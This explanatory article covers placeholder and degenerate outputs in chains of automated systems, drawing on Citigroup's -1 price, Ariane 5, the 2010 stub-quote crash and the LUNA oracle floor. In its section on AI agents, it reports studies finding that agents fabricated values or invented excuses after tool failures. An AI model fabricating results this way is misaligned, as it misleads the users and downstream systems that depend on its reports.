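# Placeholder and degenerate outputs in chains of automated systems

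## What a placeholder or degenerate output is

Automated systems mostly run in chains, in which upstream components produce outputs that downstream components use. For example, one program looks up a price, another multiplies it by a quantity, and a third places the order. A placeholder output is anything a component emits instead of a real result, such as the code -1, a preset price or a blank in a template. A degenerate output has an acceptable form but holds no information about the question, such as a constant, an empty list, a repeated phrase or a page of nonsense. The two categories overlap, and a -1 in a temperature column belongs to both. With either kind, the next component may process the output as data and act on it.

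Database researchers have studied a version of this problem for years under the name "disguised missing values". Hua and Pei (2007) described web forms in which a missing entry looks like a valid one. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines such a value formally as t.a.v = M(⊥) ∧ t.a.v ∈ dom(a), where t.a.v is the value stored in column a of row t, M(⊥) stands for a missing value in the real world, and dom(a) is the set of values the column accepts. In other words, the entry represents no real value, but the column still accepts it. The second condition causes the problem, because a database can reject a value outside the permitted set, but a value inside it passes every check on form.

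### Six kinds, with an example of each

A sentinel value is a value reserved for a special meaning, such as -1, -99 or 999 for "no data". It can also be a word, such as "NULL", which many databases use to represent an empty entry. A security researcher known as Droogie registered "NULL" as his California number plate. Schneier (2019), in *License Plate "NULL"*, reported that the state's system then assigned him every ticket that had no plate on it, $12,000 in all. The private company that runs the database removed those fines but didn't fix the fault, so he kept getting new ones. Drivers with plates such as "NOPLATE" and "NO TAG" have had similar trouble.

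A default value is the value a system uses when nobody has supplied one. The mapping firm MaxMind sells a database that matches internet addresses to places. In 2002 it chose 38°N 97°W, a rounded version of the country's centre, as the default location for American addresses it could not locate. According to Ars Technica's *Kansas couple sues IP mapping firm*, 5,000 companies came to rely on the firm's data, which placed over 600 million addresses at that point. Scammers and computer thieves who used any of those addresses were placed there too. The NZ Herald identified the spot as a farmhouse near Potwin, Kansas, whose residents sued.

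Empty results are harder to notice because "nothing found" is so often true. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data from another), describes a job-search service that recognises "full_time" and "contract" as job types but not "internship". A search for internships returns zero rows with status 200, the standard web code for success. A program reading that reply cannot tell whether the service did not recognise the search term or no internships were available.

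Unfilled template text is the letter that opens "Dear {first_name}" because the customer's record had no first name in it.

Bhadauria and colleagues give an example of an invented value. A new employee has not yet provided a tax number, but the column does not allow blanks, so the record gets 12 345 678 901. The rule against blanks makes the problem worse, because a blank would at least have been visible. Fabrication is when an automated system states a value as fact and nothing it received supports that value. The honest alternative is abstention, or answering that the value cannot be determined.

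Finally, an output can be nonsense. A text-recognition program reading a coffee-stained receipt, for example, may produce a string of stray letters and punctuation, which the accounting program then records as the name of the shop.

Some placeholders are much easier to spot than others. Bhadauria and colleagues point out that people recognise "Unknown" or -99 at a glance, while automated checks struggle with values that fall within the expected range. If a disguised value occurs only once or twice in a column and fits the general distribution, it may be impossible to detect. A made-up tax number with less tidy digits would be an example.

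### Division by zero and the semipredicate problem

Suppose a programmer writes a function that divides one number by another and must always return a number. Division by zero has no answer, so the programmer makes the function return 0 in that case. The function then returns 0 both for 0 ÷ 5, where 0 is the correct result, and for 5 ÷ 0, where 0 marks a failure. The program that receives the 0 cannot distinguish the correct result from the failure.

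No other number would work as a failure code either, because any number y is the correct result of some division (y ÷ 1, for instance). This is the semipredicate problem, in which a function that can fail reports failure with a value that could also be a legitimate result. *Common Lisp the Language, 2nd Edition*, a reference book for the Lisp family of programming languages, describes predicates (functions that answer a yes-or-no question) that return "nil" (false) when they fail and some useful value when they succeed. This works well unless nil is also a correct answer, as when a program looks up an entry and the stored entry is nil.

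Real chips behave like the programmer's function. On current Arm processors, division by zero writes zero to the destination and leaves the condition flags unchanged, according to *SDIV (quotient)* (2026), a page of the instruction specification. Condition flags are markers that a processor can set alongside a result, so here the processor gives no separate sign of the error. *Divide and Conquer* (Shore, 2014), a post on Arm's blog, describes the same behaviour on an earlier design, ARMv7-A. On two sister designs, the programmer can use a setting to choose an exception instead, an interruption that the software has to handle.

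When a program divides an integer by zero, the open chip standard RISC-V returns a result with every bit set, which is the largest possible number in unsigned arithmetic and -1 in signed arithmetic. But -1 is also the correct answer to 5 ÷ -5. According to the RISC-V specification, this choice simplifies the divider circuits, and software that needs a check can add one with a single extra instruction per division. Not everyone expects division by zero to return a value. Boichat (2020), in *Trapping integer division by zero*, wrote to a RISC-V mailing list after finding that a microcontroller returned the all-bits-set value and raised no exception, unlike most of the other architectures his team used.

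The programming language Pony returns 0 for division by zero. Its tutorial explains that if division could raise an error, programmers would have to wrap every division in error-handling code, even where they had already ruled out a zero divisor. Pony's *Divide by Zero* also warns of zeros "silently creeping through your divisions" and describes a stricter form of division for programmers worried about that. This design is defensible because it keeps ordinary division simple, but it relies on programmers remembering to check for zero divisors.

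In-band signalling means reporting a failure through the same field that carries the data. The Java coding standard of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University advises against it because programmers often forget to check for the invalid value, and later computations then treat it as valid. Its example is a method that reads characters and returns how many it read, or -1 if the input has ended. A real count can't be -1, but the program may go on to use the returned value as a position in an array. Java has no position -1 and stops with an exception. In Python, position -1 means the last item, so a program that searches a text, gets -1 for "not found" and uses it as a position will pick out the last character without raising an error. Whether a code is safe depends on what the next component does with it, and whoever chose the code may never see that component.

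A component can instead report failure separately from its data. A function can return both a result and a marker for whether it succeeded, or it can raise an exception. Some languages have a type that holds either a number or an explicit "nothing", and the programmer has to deal with both possibilities before using the number. A signalled failure is one that the component reports in such a way, for example with an error status. A silent failure arrives with a success status and looks like an ordinary result.

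The older engineering literature uses these words a little differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes signalled from unsignalled failures, but reserves "silent failure" for a component that delivers nothing, which is close to the opposite of its meaning here. It also notes that the mechanism for detecting failures can itself fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss. A separate channel for reporting failures therefore doesn't guarantee that they are reported, as with the job-search service, which had a status field but put "success" in it.

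### From a missing reading to a wrong action

In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, the failure of one component appears to the next as a fault coming from outside, and the error can spread from there. Placeholder outputs follow a narrower path, with the same four steps each time:

1. A component fails or lacks data.
2. It emits a value of acceptable form.
3. The information that the value is not real disappears at a boundary between components.
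4. A later component acts on the value.

In an invented example, an office thermometer sends a reading every five minutes, and a heating controller runs the boiler whenever the average of the last twelve readings is below 20 °C. The room is at 21 °C when a loose wire briefly disconnects the sensor. With no reading available, the thermometer sends -999, as its manual specifies. Because -999 is a number, it fits the message's single numeric field for temperature, and the message goes out like any other.

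A logging program sits between the thermometer and the controller, and its author never saw the manual. The program stores −999 as a temperature and computes an hourly average of (11 × 21 − 999) ÷ 12 = −64 °C. The controller compares −64 with 20 and starts the boiler. The boiler keeps running, however warm the office gets, until the bad reading drops out of the average an hour later.

The third step passes on neither the meaning of the code, which is in the manual, nor the code itself, which is lost in the averaging. A check for -999 inside the controller would therefore find nothing. A check for absurd temperatures would still catch -64 °C. But if the logging program had averaged 1,000 readings instead of twelve, the result would have been 19.98 °C, which is an ordinary office temperature and just low enough to start the boiler. The best time to check for a sentinel value is before any arithmetic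 is done with it.

Designers can also add a safeguard at the last step. A hard block prevents an action. For example, the controller does not start the boiler if the average is below -30 °C. A soft block gives a warning but lets someone override it. For example, a caretaker gets a message and presses "continue".

The same path can occur in systems without thermometers. In 2022, a missing-price code followed it in a mistaken order at the bank Citigroup. The upstream component can also be a price oracle, a service that supplies market prices to programs running on a blockchain. A lending program downstream then acts on whatever price it receives.

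### AI agents and their tools

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and reading their replies. The model only produces text, so each tool call is a written request to a program such as a database, a search service or a file system. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, runs the call and passes back the result. Many failures are signalled, as when a file lacks permissions or a web service returns an error code. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with the harder case, in which the reply is well formed and the status code is 200 (success), but the number is wrong. Its remedy relies on invariants, which are relations that must hold between correct results, so a violation proves an error. For example, a search for part-time jobs in Leeds should not return more rows than a search for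 all jobs there. If it does, the harness can withhold the result before the model reads it.

Unlike the heating controller, which only compares the reading with 20, an agent can notice that -999 °C is impossible and report the problem. It can also fill the gap with a value it made up, which makes the agent the source of the next placeholder. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that downstream components can respond to a failure if the agent admits it, but not if the agent silently fabricates an output.

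### Ordinary wrong answers and deliberate attacks

Many wrong outputs are not placeholders, because they still depend on the right answer. *Data Engineering for Data Analytics* (2020) describes a hospital dataset with a column for height in centimetres, in which around 200 patients had their height in metres. An entry of 1.75 is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but multiplying it by 100 gives the patient's height, which can't be recovered from a placeholder such as -99. One test is whether the output would have changed if the truth had been different. An ordinary wrong answer usually would have changed, whereas a fully degenerate output is statistically independent of the right answer.

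The test gives clear results at the extremes and less clear ones in between. Missing values can carry information. If nurses skip the height measurement for patients too ill to stand, a reader can infer from -99 that the patient may be seriously ill, though not how tall they are. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". A language model's estimate may be an educated guess that comes close to the truth, but presenting it as a figure from a database is still fabrication. If a service returns the first 100 of 340 records without indicating that there are more, the records are real but the list falsely appears complete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines silent failure broadly enough to include this: the call appears to succeed, the information is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task, and nobody tells the downstream user or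 agent about the limitation.

Attacks differ from placeholders in their purpose. Avižienis and colleagues sort human-made faults by whether someone meant to cause harm, and call a malicious fault from outside the system an attack. A placeholder can arise without an adversary, though it may still be deliberate. Chip designers chose what division by zero returns, and people type false phone numbers into web forms to protect their privacy.

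Droogie is a borderline case because he chose "NULL" on purpose, although the flaw in the database was an accident. The Irish Times' *€10,700 in speeding tickets after invisibility test goes wrong* reports that he hoped police computers would treat his tickets as incomplete and the fines as unpursuable. In-band signalling makes this possible because anyone who controls the data can also send the code. Phone enthusiasts exploited the same weakness in the 1960s and 1970s, when telephone networks carried their control tones on the same line as the voice and a caller with a tone generator could route calls for free.

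## Missing-data codes that enter calculations

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created instructions to sell $444 billion of them. Two British regulators later fined the subsidiary a total of £61.6 million for weak trading controls, and their notices reconstruct the morning almost minute by minute. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order from the trader's screen to the market. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds details about the warnings and about how the bank had tested its systems.

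### Citigroup's missing index price

A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, which are contracts whose value follows the index. The bank would lose money on the other side of that trade if share prices fell, so the trader set out to offset part of the risk by selling a basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, and at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system. PTE had separate fields for a basket's dollar value and its number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field.

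PTE also displayed a value for the order, which it calculated by multiplying the number of units by the index price. On its default setting it took the previous day's closing price from an outside data feed. The feed was down that morning, so the price defaulted to -1. The two calculations compare as follows:

- With the real price: 58,000,000 × $7,684.40 = $445.7 billion (the regulators give $444 billion)
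- With the default price: 58,000,000 × -1 = -58,000,000

The trader saw the size they expected in this field and clicked "Execute". The minus sign may not have seemed strange on an order to sell. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

Most other codes would have been safer here. Multiplying by -1 changes only the sign, so the screen showed the number the trader had typed with a minus sign in front. A default of 0 would have given a value of 0, and -999 would have given about -$58 billion. Either value might have prompted someone to check the order. The -1 would also have made a correct order look wrong, because $58 million at the real price is about 7,548 units of the index, which the screen would have shown as -7,548.

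### How the hard and soft blocks performed

At 08:56 PTE opened a window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings came from hard blocks. PTE had two hard blocks, which limited the order for each company's shares to $2 billion and 200 million shares. Together they stopped 58 of the 349 orders in the basket. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click on "Override soft warnings", without scrolling down.

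One of the soft blocks did apply to the whole basket, with a threshold of $100 million. It went off, but without an index price it could not show the basket's total value, or "wave notional". Its message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The missing price had therefore disabled two checks, because it had also produced a believable number in the value field. Unlike that field, the warning showed that data was missing, but it was at the bottom of a list of 711 messages and the trader never reached it.

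A second window then asked for final confirmation, listing the 291 remaining orders and their total value of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader clicked "OK" even though this total was correct, which makes it harder to say how much difference the -1 made. But the trader had deliberately checked the order's size in the value field, which would have shown about $444 billion with a working feed. The -1 probably removed the best chance of a person catching the mistake.

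The orders went on to CitiSmart, the bank's automated trading system. The FCA's figures show what happened to them:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
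| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

CitiSmart rejected the seven orders because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday, so missing data could stop an order at this stage. It sent the rest to an algorithm that spreads trades over the day, which limited the damage because only a small part of each order had reached the market by the time anyone intervened.

The people monitoring CitiSmart did not intervene. Within six seconds it had produced 284 alerts, one for each order, but the alerts did not block any orders, and the desk covering for absent colleagues did not pass the alerts on. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the order had been cancelled. One automatic control suspended trading in a share if its price moved 15% from its level when the order arrived, and it suspended only eight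 orders. The bank had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, and had not reviewed it since.

The trader found the error at 09:07. A risk screen should have shown that the bank would gain if shares rose, but it showed an $800 million exposure in the opposite direction, and the figure was growing. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares outside the UK had briefly fallen by just over 4%. The bank lost $48 million.

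A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped all the orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had never extended it to London. The limit was $4 billion at the time of the incident. Both regulators describe this block as the primary control against this kind of error. The FCA adds that a second limit would also have been enough. PTE already blocked orders sent straight to exchanges if they exceeded 95% of average daily trading volume. If the bank had applied that rule to orders going through CitiSmart, it would have cancelled every order in the basket.

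Citigroup added both limits on 13 May 2022, 11 days after the incident. It had already cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million. The 291 orders that got through under the old limit averaged about $670 million, so the lower limit would have caught many of them.

A limit on the basket's value can fail if that value is calculated from a missing price. If the New York rule had relied on the same index price, it would have compared -$58 million with $4 billion and let the order through. PTE could also add up the individual orders, as the final confirmation window shows, and a limit based on that sum would not have depended on the missing price.

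### How -1, 0, null and NaN behave

A program can store missing data as null, as many databases do, or as NaN, instead of using a code such as -1. NaN, short for "not a number", is a special value in the standard format computers use for decimal numbers. Dividing 0 by 0 in that format produces NaN, and many data-analysis tools also use it for missing entries.

The table shows what each would have done to Citigroup's calculation and to a $4 billion limit. The last column gives the average of 10, 20 and a missing entry. The row for null follows SQL, the standard database query language.

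| Missing entry stored as | 58,000,000 × price | Above $4 billion? | $4 billion or less? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | -58,000,000 | No | Yes | 9.67 |
| 0 | 0 | No | Yes | 10 |
| Null | Null | Unknown | Unknown | 15 |
| NaN | NaN | No | No | NaN |

When -1 or 0 stands for a missing value, arithmetic treats it like any other number, and the result doesn't show that anything was missing. Adding to null or NaN, or multiplying it, usually gives null or NaN again, so a later component can still detect that the result is not a real value. SQL averages are an exception because they leave nulls out. If one of three entries is null, SQL correctly averages the other two, but the result doesn't show that the third was missing.

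Comparisons are more dangerous. Suppose a programmer writes a hard block as "if the order's value is above $4 billion, cancel the order". When the price is missing, the order's value is NaN. Every test of whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to a number is false, so the condition for cancelling isn't met and the order goes through. The rule "if the order's value is $4 billion or less, send the order; otherwise cancel it" is equivalent for ordinary numbers, but it cancels the order when the value is NaN, because the condition for sending it is false.

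Adding a range check does not fix the first rule. "Cancel if the value is below zero or above $4 billion" catches Citigroup's -58,000,000 but passes NaN, which is neither below zero nor above $4 billion. NaN is not equal to itself, so an ordinary equality test cannot find it, and programming languages provide a separate test.

Null values can similarly pass limits. If an analyst asks a database for all orders above $4 billion and then for all orders not above $4 billion, an order with a null value appears in neither list. SQL also lets designers attach rules to a column, such as "the value must be $4 billion or less", but the database rejects an entry only if the result of the check is false. A null makes the result "unknown", so the database accepts the entry.

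These behaviours also vary between systems. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, ranks NaN above every other number, so the first version of the hard block would work there. In Java, converting NaN to a whole number gives 0. A missing price can also change form as it moves between programs. JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, cannot represent NaN, and JavaScript's standard conversion writes null instead. If a second JavaScript program reads that null and multiplies it by 58,000,000, the result is 0, which passes the limit. No step raises an error, and each program follows the rules of its language.

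### Disguised missing data

A missing-data code stored in a dataset can distort every later analysis, sometimes for years, whereas Citigroup's -1 affected one order. Hua and Pei take the term "disguised missing data" from a 2006 paper by Ronald Pearson. They report that Pearson showed such values can shift even simple statistics, including the standard deviation (a measure of how widely values are spread), and make correlations and other statistical tests misleading.

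One example is a set of medical records for 768 women of Pima heritage, often used to test programs that predict diabetes. R Documentation's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* notes that the index of the repository distributing the data listed it as having no missing values. But some of the women have a blood pressure or body mass index of 0, which is impossible in a living person. Hua and Pei's results imply that at least 374 of the women, nearly half, have a 0 for insulin. At least 227 have a 0 for the thickness of a skin fold on the arm, 35 for blood pressure and 11 for body mass index.

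A 0 for number of pregnancies is an ordinary answer, recorded for at least 110 of the women, so a rule that treats every 0 as "missing" would be wrong. The corrected version described in R Documentation's *pima_diabetes* therefore replaces zeros with an explicit marker in every other column. Another version, described in R Documentation's *Diabetes in Pima Indian Women*, drops the insulin column and keeps the 532 records that are otherwise complete.

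Some missing-data codes look much more like real values. Hua and Pei found that 63 of the women were recorded as 21 years old, and suggested that 21 might have been the default when nobody had collected an age. It was also the minimum age for inclusion in the data, so the cluster could be real. In reports of harmful drug reactions sent to the US Food and Drug Administration in early 2004, they found a suspicious number of reactions dated 1 January 2003, which agreed with Pearson's earlier analysis. Someone who knows only the year might well enter 1 January, and if an analyst uses that date to calculate the time between a dose and a reaction, the result can be wrong by months.

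The effect on an average is easy to calculate. If the real values average m, and a share p of the entries hold the code s, then:

reported average = (1 - p) × m + p × s

If a fraction p of the entries are missing and recorded as the code s, the average moves by p × (s - m), where m is the average of the real values. Suppose real blood pressure readings average 72 and 1% of the entries are missing. With -999 as the code, the reported average drops to 61.3, which a doctor might question. With 0 as the code, it is 71.3, which looks fine.

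In the Pima data, 35 zeros among 768 readings would lower an average of 72 to 68.7, a fall of less than 5%. The median, or middle value, would barely move. The standard deviation would change much more. If it were 12 for the real readings, the zeros would raise it to about 19. Many checks for unusual values base their cutoffs on the standard deviation, so the zeros make other errors harder to detect.

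Zeros can also create false correlations. If the same women lack both a blood pressure reading and a skin-fold measurement, both columns contain 0 in those women's rows. A program will then find that low blood pressure goes with thin skin folds, even if the two are unrelated among the women who were measured.

Codes can still be useful because they can record why an answer is missing, which a single null cannot. DS100's *Missing Values and Records*, a chapter of a data science textbook, describes the DAWN survey of emergency-room visits, in which many questions use -7 for "not applicable", -8 for "not documented" and -9 for "missing". But these distinctions help only analysts who have read the codebook.

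### Ariane 5's diagnostic data

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Inquiry Board traced the loss to the rocket's two guidance units, which measured its orientation and movement (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). A main computer used these measurements to steer the engine nozzles. The two units had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup.

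The failure began in software that aligned the units before launch. The software served no purpose after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement inherited from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, and one of the software's variables became too large to convert to a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. The program tried to convert it anyway, and the conversion failed.

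The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such a failure. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, partly to limit the processor's load and partly because they believed the values would stay within a safe range. Nobody had checked that belief against Ariane 5's planned flight path.

The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. As it failed, the active unit sent the main computer a diagnostic pattern meant to describe the fault. The computer treated the pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a change of direction that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

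Citigroup's screen did not separately show that the price was missing, whereas the guidance unit had detected its own failure. The specification required the unit to report any failure on the databus, the shared line that also carried its measurements. A receiver could therefore mistake the report for a measurement, which is the usual weakness of in-band signalling.

Recognising the pattern would not have saved the rocket. The board concluded that the loss was inevitable once both units had stopped, because the main computer no longer had any correct information about the rocket's orientation. The misread pattern explains why the rocket swerved when it did, but the loss came from a design error that both units shared and from the rule that a unit must shut down after any software exception. The engineers had written that rule for random hardware faults, against which a backup works well.

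The board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending "best effort data". In its view, the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. This would have suited Ariane 5, where the equipment was working and the failed calculation was irrelevant to the flight. In other systems the best estimate may be badly wrong, and the sending unit would need to flag it as an estimate for the receiving computer.

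The board also recommended checking the range of every variable passed between components and testing the complete system with as much real equipment as possible. Before the launch, engineers had simulated the whole flight many times, but with software models instead of the real guidance units. The board found that including the real units could have revealed the fault. The Prudential Regulation Authority similarly criticized Citigroup 28 years later for testing its trading systems one at a time, without following an order from one system to the next.

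## Placeholder and substitute prices in automated markets

Citigroup's order system used -1 in 2022 because it had no price. Firms also post prices they don't intend to trade at, and programs substitute a price when the real one is missing or looks suspicious. Real trades can happen at either kind of price because the programs that match orders and enforce loans only compare numbers.

### Stub quotes and the crash of 6 May 2010

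A market maker is a firm that commits to continuously quoting a price at which it will buy a share and a price at which it will sell one, so that other investors have someone to trade with. Until December 2010, American rules required both prices but did little to keep them realistic. A firm that wanted to stay out of the market for a while could offer to buy at a penny and sell at $100,000. The SEC (2010), which regulates American stock markets, calls such an offer a "stub quote" because it is so far from the market price that the firm doesn't intend anyone to accept it. InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* (2010) describes stub quotes as placeholders. They are also degenerate outputs, since they contain no information about what the share is worth.

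On ordinary days stub quotes did no harm, because better offers stood in front of them. An investor who places a market order, which is an instruction to trade immediately at whatever price is available, gets the best price first and moves to the next one only when the first runs out. In an invented example, these are the offers to buy a $40 share:

- 300 shares at $40.00
- 200 shares at $39.90
- 5,000 shares at $0.01 (a stub quote)

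Someone who sells 300 shares gets $40 a share, but someone who sells 1,000 gets that price only for the first 300, then $39.90 a share for the next 200 and one cent a share for the remaining 500.

On 6 May 2010 many of the realistic offers disappeared from the American stock market. Share prices were already down that day when, shortly after 2:30 p.m., they fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. InvestmentNews put the temporary loss at $862 billion. In *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written within two weeks, staff at the two responsible regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, suspected that electronic market makers had withdrawn while automatic sell orders kept arriving. Some of these were stop-loss orders, which investors set up in advance to sell a share if it falls to a chosen price. The common kind becomes a market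 order once triggered, and it may push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop-loss order.

In their final report, published that September, the regulators counted over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier. Some trades were at a penny or less and others at $100,000. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, briefly sold for one cent.

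Most securities did not trade at these prices. In the preliminary findings, about 86% of securities never fell 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price. Exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share, made up about 70% of the securities that fell 60% or more.

Short sales accounted for about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 p.m., and about 90% in the next five minutes. A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. Shares sold at a penny can hardly be bought back for less, so few of these sellers can have chosen the price. They probably placed market orders that were filled at a penny because no better bids were left.

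The exchanges cancelled trades that were 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price. This helped people who had sold at a penny, but someone who had sold at 55% below the earlier price had to accept the loss. Cancelling trades could also hurt buyers. If someone had bought shares at a penny and quickly resold them at $30, cancelling the first trade would mean they had sold shares they didn't own. The SEC later approved rules that set out in advance when exchanges would cancel trades.

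### Quoting rules and price bands since 2010

From 6 December 2010, market makers had to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best price available nationally. For shares in the main indexes, the limit was 8% for most of the day and 20% near the start and end. For other shares, it was 30%. A quote could drift another 1.5 percentage points before the firm had to replace it. For most of the day, a market maker's new offer to buy a $40 share in a main index could be no lower than $36.80.

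The limits have barely changed. FINRA's *6272. Character of Quotations*, a rule of the American brokers' self-regulatory body last amended in December 2025, still has the 8% and 20% limits. For other shares, the limit is 28% if the price is at least $1 and 30% if it is lower. If no national best price exists, the firm must measure the distance from the last reported sale, a substitute price that could be out of date in a fast market. During a trading halt, the rule suspends the duty to quote within these limits, so a firm doesn't have to invent a price when there is no market.

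A second protection, the "limit up-limit down" plan, prevents anyone from trading a share outside a price band. Regulators approved it as a pilot in May 2012. The exchanges' own review, the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, found no need to recalibrate the bands. The stub quote rule keeps market makers' unrealistic offers out of the list. If an unrealistic offer from anyone else gets in, the price bands prevent a trade at that price.

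Both arrangements date from when exchanges closed at night. In 2026 the SEC approved phased price bands for overnight trading. According to a filing by the LULD Plan, the new hours and the bands were both expected to start on 6 December 2026. EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026) reports that the New York Stock Exchange's session will run from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m.

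*Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026) reports that speakers at a roundtable warned the proposed limit bands could create a different problem by leaving some shares trading at unrealistic values. Suppose bad news at midnight justifies a 35% fall in a share with a 20% limit. The price can't go below the limit, and a program that treats it as the current market value will value the share much too highly. This had already happened in cryptocurrency markets, where several protective limits became the price.

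### Goldman Sachs's $1 orders

A default price can also turn an order that nobody meant to send into a trade. On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs was using new software to match its own options orders with those of clients. An option is a contract giving its holder the right to buy or sell something, usually 100 shares, at a set price. The SEC (2015) found that a configuration error turned "contingent" orders, which should have become active only under certain conditions, into live orders, all priced at $1.

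The bank sent about 16,000 of these orders to exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began. Within minutes of the opening, other firms had traded about 1.5 million contracts with the bank.

$1 is an ordinary price for an option, unlike -1. It would be roughly right for some of the contracts and badly wrong for others. If a bank sells an option at $1 per share when it is worth $6, the buyer gains $500 on each 100-share contract.

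Goldman had two safeguards that could have limited the damage. One compared order prices with the market, but it allowed a much wider range of prices before regular trading hours than during the day. The SEC found that the daytime range would have stopped thousands of the orders. It did not say that the range would have stopped all of them, perhaps because $1 was close to the right price for some options.

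The other safeguard was a set of hard blocks in the software that shut off outgoing orders if the bank sent them too quickly. An employee was able to lift several of these blocks that day. The SEC found that the bank had not properly distributed its policies on the blocks and that the responsible staff did not fully understand those policies.

The exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also criticized a separate control, which it did not connect to the incident. The bank calculated how much of its capital was at risk only every 30 minutes, and nothing stopped orders automatically if the figure was too high. Even with an automatic stop, a check every 30 minutes would have come too late, because 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes.

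### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited $81 trillion to a customer's account instead of $280. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the bank's ordinary system had held up the payment, so an employee had to enter it by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The screen's amount field came pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete.

The zeros were a default value that stood for an empty field. Zeros placed before a number don't change it, but each zero after it multiplies it by ten, so 280 followed by ten zeros is 2.8 trillion. Leaving the field empty or rejecting any amount larger than the bank's total assets would have prevented this.

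The employee who entered the payment and the one who checked it both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the credit went through, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. No money left Citigroup. The bank said its other controls would have stopped a payment of this size from going out, which seems likely, since it could not have raised $81 trillion.

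### How price oracles trigger liquidations

Lending programs on blockchains leave much less time to detect a bad price. Such a program can read only data stored on its own blockchain, so it cannot look up a currency's price on an exchange. A price oracle collects prices from outside and posts them on the blockchain. The program uses them to determine how much each customer may borrow and when to take their collateral, the assets deposited as security.

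A typical loan works as follows, with invented numbers:

1. A borrower deposits 10 coins. The oracle's price is $2,000, so the program values them at $20,000.
2. The borrower takes out $14,000. The program allows a debt of up to 80% of the collateral's value, which is $16,000.
3. The oracle posts a new price of $1,700. The limit falls to $13,600, which is less than the debt.
4. Anyone may now repay part of the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus. With a 5% bonus, a person who repays $7,000 gets coins worth $7,350, or about 4.3 coins.

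The last step is a liquidation. It protects the people whose money the program has lent out, because the program can't take a borrower to court. The bonus gives traders a reason to act, and they run bots that look for such loans around the clock.

If the program's price for the collateral is too low, bots can liquidate borrowers whose loans were sound. If it is too high, people can borrow more than their collateral is worth and never repay, leaving lenders with "bad debt", which is debt that the remaining collateral can't cover.

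### The minimum price of LUNA

In May 2022 the cryptocurrency LUNA lost almost all its value within days. The lending programs Venus and Blizz accepted it as collateral and took its price from Chainlink, a large oracle provider. Chainlink's feed had a minimum price of $0.10. In a statement quoted in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*, Chainlink described this minimum as a "circuit breaker" that protects against flash crashes and market manipulation. The precaution is reasonable for a currency that normally trades at many dollars, because a reported price of five cents is more likely to be an error than the true price.

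In this case, LUNA's low price was real. Venus said LUNA stayed at $0.107 on its platform while the market price was $0.01, according to AMBCrypto's *Chainlink*. The market price eventually fell to $0.00005, according to DefiLlama's *LUNA Collapse in May 2022*.

At a market price of $0.01, $1,000 bought 100,000 LUNA, which Venus valued at $10,700. If a program lends up to half the value of the collateral, the buyer can borrow $5,350 in other currencies and walk away with a profit of $4,350. More generally, this works whenever

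share of value lent × oracle price > market price

With a share of one half and an oracle price of $0.107, the trade is profitable at any market price below about 5.4 cents. As LUNA's price kept falling, the profit per dollar spent grew.

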